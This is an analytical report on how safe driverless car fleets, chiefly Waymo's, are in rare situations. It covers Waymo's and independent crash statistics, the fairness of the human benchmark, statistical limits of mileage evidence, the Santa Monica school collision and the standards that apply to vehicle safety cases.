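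A recent satellite image can prepare a car for an unusual layout, such as a junction of six streets or a lane that ends behind a stationary lorry. An HD map can do the same more precisely and can add traffic rules. Flooding is partly predictable because a map can record where a road dips. Kurrant, in an article that argues for real-time environmental data, describes Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads as essentially geofencing and map updates. A map can keep cars away from a risky dip during a storm, but it can't show whether the dip is flooded now.

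A mattress on a motorway would be large enough to appear in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, covering about 7 by 5 of them. But a satellite would have to pass over after the mattress fell, and somebody would have to process the image and send a warning before the next car arrived, a few seconds later on a busy road.

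## How safe are driverless fleets in rare situations?

Crash statistics don't include the times a car steers safely around a mattress. If the car hits the mattress or another car, a US operator may have to report the crash to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. Most of the best safety evidence comes from these reports, which mix ordinary driving with unusual situations. The evidence is strongest for Waymo, because other US operators don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver.

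### Waymo's own figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had travelled 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On 24 September, Waymo announced that these cars had been in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo had earlier reported 92% fewer over 170 million miles and, in *From the road* (2026), 94% fewer over 220 million.

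Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, which allows a fair comparison with a single company's cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

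Roughly 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, then without the adjustment the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

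| Crashes with | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

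The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate. Their calculation treats the human rate as exact and crashes as independent of one another.

The headline figure of 95% is based on three serious crashes. If the human rate stayed near 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, all of Waymo's announcements this year are consistent with the same three crashes, and the percentage rose because the cars drove another 100 million miles without a fourth. A fourth would lower the figure to 93%. The count could still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify crashes as serious and lists them as "unknown" until it gets the reports.

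The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The latest data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type against 404 expected. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against 169 expected), which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

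### Independent studies

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has checked the comparison independently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that US operators filed from 2021 to 2024. At the time, operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which few drivers would report to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, about 22% of 736.

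Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Based on 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the injury crash rate was 81% lower, which nearly matches Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but that figure is based on few miles.

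Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second result is reassuring, because we might expect a car that brakes for anything unfamiliar to be hit from behind more often.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven vehicles have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every US operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across the path of an oncoming one was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human-driven ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. But in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Cautious stops could explain this difference, but so could the many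 ordinary stops that robotaxis make to pick people up.

Both studies depend on descriptions that the operators wrote. Jang had an AI model read them and then compared its answers with the damage recorded in a separate part of each report. In 26 crashes the damage indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang attributes this mismatch to the operators' wording. IIHS used human readers, who may be harder to mislead, but they relied on the same kind of text.

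### Other operators

The IIHS sample contains 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Calculating crash rates would require knowing how far the cars drove.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that California's regulator collected from Cruise to compare driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven ride-hail cars. It found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise's figure rests on only about 750,000 miles. Still, one company's good record isn't evidence that another company's cars are safe.

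*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that the whole US industry had 9.4 incidents with injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's share of the total, which could be 49% or 68% depending on the source. Those shares would give rates of roughly 4 and 7, both below the 2024 rate. But in 2025 NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to report some minor scrapes, which may account for part of the fall.

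### Is the human benchmark fair?

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Jacobs points out that comparing Waymo's cars with attentive drivers would be a harder test. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers cover. If attentive drivers had half as many crashes as the average, Waymo's cars would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes and 64% fewer injury crashes than they do. Half is a guess, but attentive drivers would have to be about twenty times safer than average to match Waymo's three serious crashes.

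Newer cars crash less, but this explains very little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles of its driving. Its injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models.

Another objection is that robotaxis are often empty, with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, and that this explains about 42% of the gap in how often crashes injure somebody. Among the more severe crashes in the sample, 28% of those involving a driverless vehicle caused an injury, but the share was 44% when somebody was on board. If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion, there would be about 285 instead of 183, and the reduction would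 be 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set them off are also down by 82%. Empty cars therefore inflate the reduction in injury crashes somewhat but can't account for most of it.

The choice of roads is harder to correct for. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the part of the city but not for the time of day. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than humans do, when crash rates are higher, the comparison understates Waymo's safety.

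The results for poor light are mixed. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found that accidents were less likely with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones in most conditions but, as Jang reports, 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Their data include driver-assistance systems, so the result may be weak evidence about robotaxis. IIHS found that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, but that could be because Waymo drives more at night.

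According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This matters for rare situations because an operator can also withdraw its cars from places where they struggle. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. People who drive badly through roadworks still drive through them, and any crashes they have there count in the human benchmark. Choosing easier conditions is a legitimate way to keep passengers safe, but the resulting crash rate applies only to the conditions the operator chose.

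### What mileage can prove

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a certain kind of event. If the true rate is λ per mile and the events are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λN). The highest rate that the data leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make this chance 5%:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/N ≈ 3/N

US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. If the human rate is taken as exactly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it does better. Waymo has not driven that far, and its cars have been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a crash in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in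 the formula becomes 6.3, and the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than that, but the number of deaths can't yet establish it. Waymo says the same, so it combines deaths with serious injuries.

Small improvements take far longer to demonstrate. If a fleet really had 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, it would need to drive about 5.4 billion miles for an even chance of showing a difference at this level of confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 26 years. Differences in minor crashes can be detected in fewer miles because those crashes happen more often. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo considered 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events.

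The same formula works for a single kind of surprise if N is the number of times the cars meet it. A situation that comes up once per million miles would come up about 127 times in 127 million miles. If the cars handled it correctly every time, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/127, or 2.4%. After 271 million miles, the bound falls to 1.1%. A situation that comes up once per 100 million miles would have come up about three times, and after three successes the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. In Koopman's imaginary world with a long tail, the cars would have met fewer than 300 of the 100,000 kinds of surprise.

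So no amount of mileage can establish that a car is safe in one particular rare event, but mileage does put an upper limit on the harm from all rare events together. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes in those 271 million miles, including any caused by situations they weren't prepared for. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.8, or one serious crash per 35 million miles, compared with about one per 4.7 million for human drivers. Any rare situations that the cars handle terribly must be infrequent or mild enough to stay under that limit.

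This reasoning assumes that future miles resemble past ones. That stops being true when a fleet moves to a snowy city. A software update can also change how the cars drive, like the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and argues that separating them by version would leave too little data for each. That is only partly true for serious injuries. The cars drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026. If they had no serious crash in that time, as the announcements suggest, the upper bound on the rate for those three months alone is one per 17 million miles, still far below the human rate.

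The formula also assumes that events are independent. An earthquake that disrupts a thousand cars in the same minute counts as one event, however many crashes it causes. A fleet that has never been through an earthquake has no record to extrapolate from.

### The Santa Monica collision

We can also judge a driverless car by asking what a good human driver would have done in the same crash. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school was travelling at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner.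 She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

The NTSB gives no speed at impact. Waymo said the car had slowed to less than 6 mph and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company calls this modelled driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The model estimates when a sober driver already looking at the hazard would begin to brake, and a simulation then puts that driver in the same situation.

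The comparison between Waymo's car and the modelled human driver depends heavily on response time. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph, as the car did, takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph, as the modelled human would have, takes 1.2 metres. At its original speed, the car covers the 2-metre difference in 0.26 seconds, so Waymo's claim implies that its software began to brake about a quarter of a second before the modelled human would have. That is plausible for a computer, but if the modelled human had reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact would have been at under 12 mph instead of 14.

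A bigger problem is that the comparison seems to assume a human driver would have approached at the same speed as the car. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. On the assumptions above, the same attentive driver approaching at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, and many careful drivers would have stayed slow while passing a line of cars with children getting out.

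Waymo's claim can therefore be right about the last second and still leave out the most important decision, which was how fast to approach the school. A model that compared whole approaches, including the choice of speed, would be a better test, but it would be harder to build because careful people differ more in how fast they drive than in how fast they react.

### What crash rates leave out

Crash rates leave out problems that don't cause a crash, such as a Waymo passing a loading school bus without hitting anyone, or the long stops during the San Francisco blackout. They would also leave out a patient who got worse in an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car. Nor do they count requests for remote help, so two fleets could have the same crash rate even if one needed a hundred times as much help.

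Waymo's count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't touched. If a robotaxi stops in a fast lane and the next driver swerves into a third car, for example, the crash isn't counted. The human benchmark has the same gap, so the comparison is fair as long as robotaxis cause such crashes no more often than people do. That isn't obvious, given how robotaxis sometimes stop.

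These crash studies measure the whole operation, including the remote staff, the stored maps and the decision to keep cars off certain roads. None isolates the effect of remote assistance, out-of-distribution detection or maps. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, but does not estimate how much. Researchers have tested detectors and maps mostly by how accurately they label objects or draw lanes, and trials of connected roads have largely measured how human drivers behave.

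An operator could study remote assistance without putting anyone at risk. Each time a car asks for help, its software could record what it would have done if no one had answered, and engineers could simulate the result. They could then count how often the remote agent's advice prevented a crash, caused one or made no difference. The effect of maps would be even easier to study, since the operator could replay recorded drives with the map removed.

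### Safety cases and standards

Crash rates can only be measured after crashes happen, so a developer also has to argue in advance that its cars are safe enough. This structured argument, called a safety case, is made of claims and the evidence behind them. Two standards deal with hazards that nobody has identified yet.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a car misreads a towed pickup. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers fix the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones through varied simulations, analysis of the system's weaknesses and long test drives. The developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep watching for new hazards after launch.

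UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle has to address. It requires the developer to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. If the safety case claims that the cars stay out of floodwater, for example, the developer should count how often they enter it. If a car is washed off a road, the developer should correct the safety case as well as the software.

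Neither standard can list the unknown hazards, but a developer can estimate how many are left. According to a rule known as Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is about

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of surprises seen)

The estimate is close to zero in Koopman's world with 100 kinds of surprise, where almost no kind appears only once, and about 99% in his world with 100,000 kinds, where nearly every surprise is of a different kind. If an operator published this ratio for its own fleet, outsiders would learn more about rare situations than they would from another hundred million miles of crash data. The ratio depends on how finely the engineers divide surprises into kinds, so they would have to set those categories in advance.

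Waymo says it evaluates every new software version against set criteria before release, and that its safety case aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk". It uses crash data to check that process afterward. The injury record suggests the process works well for ordinary collisions. But the August 2025 update presumably went through the same process, and cars that received it drove past school buses. Some Waymos still did so after the company changed the software again in November.
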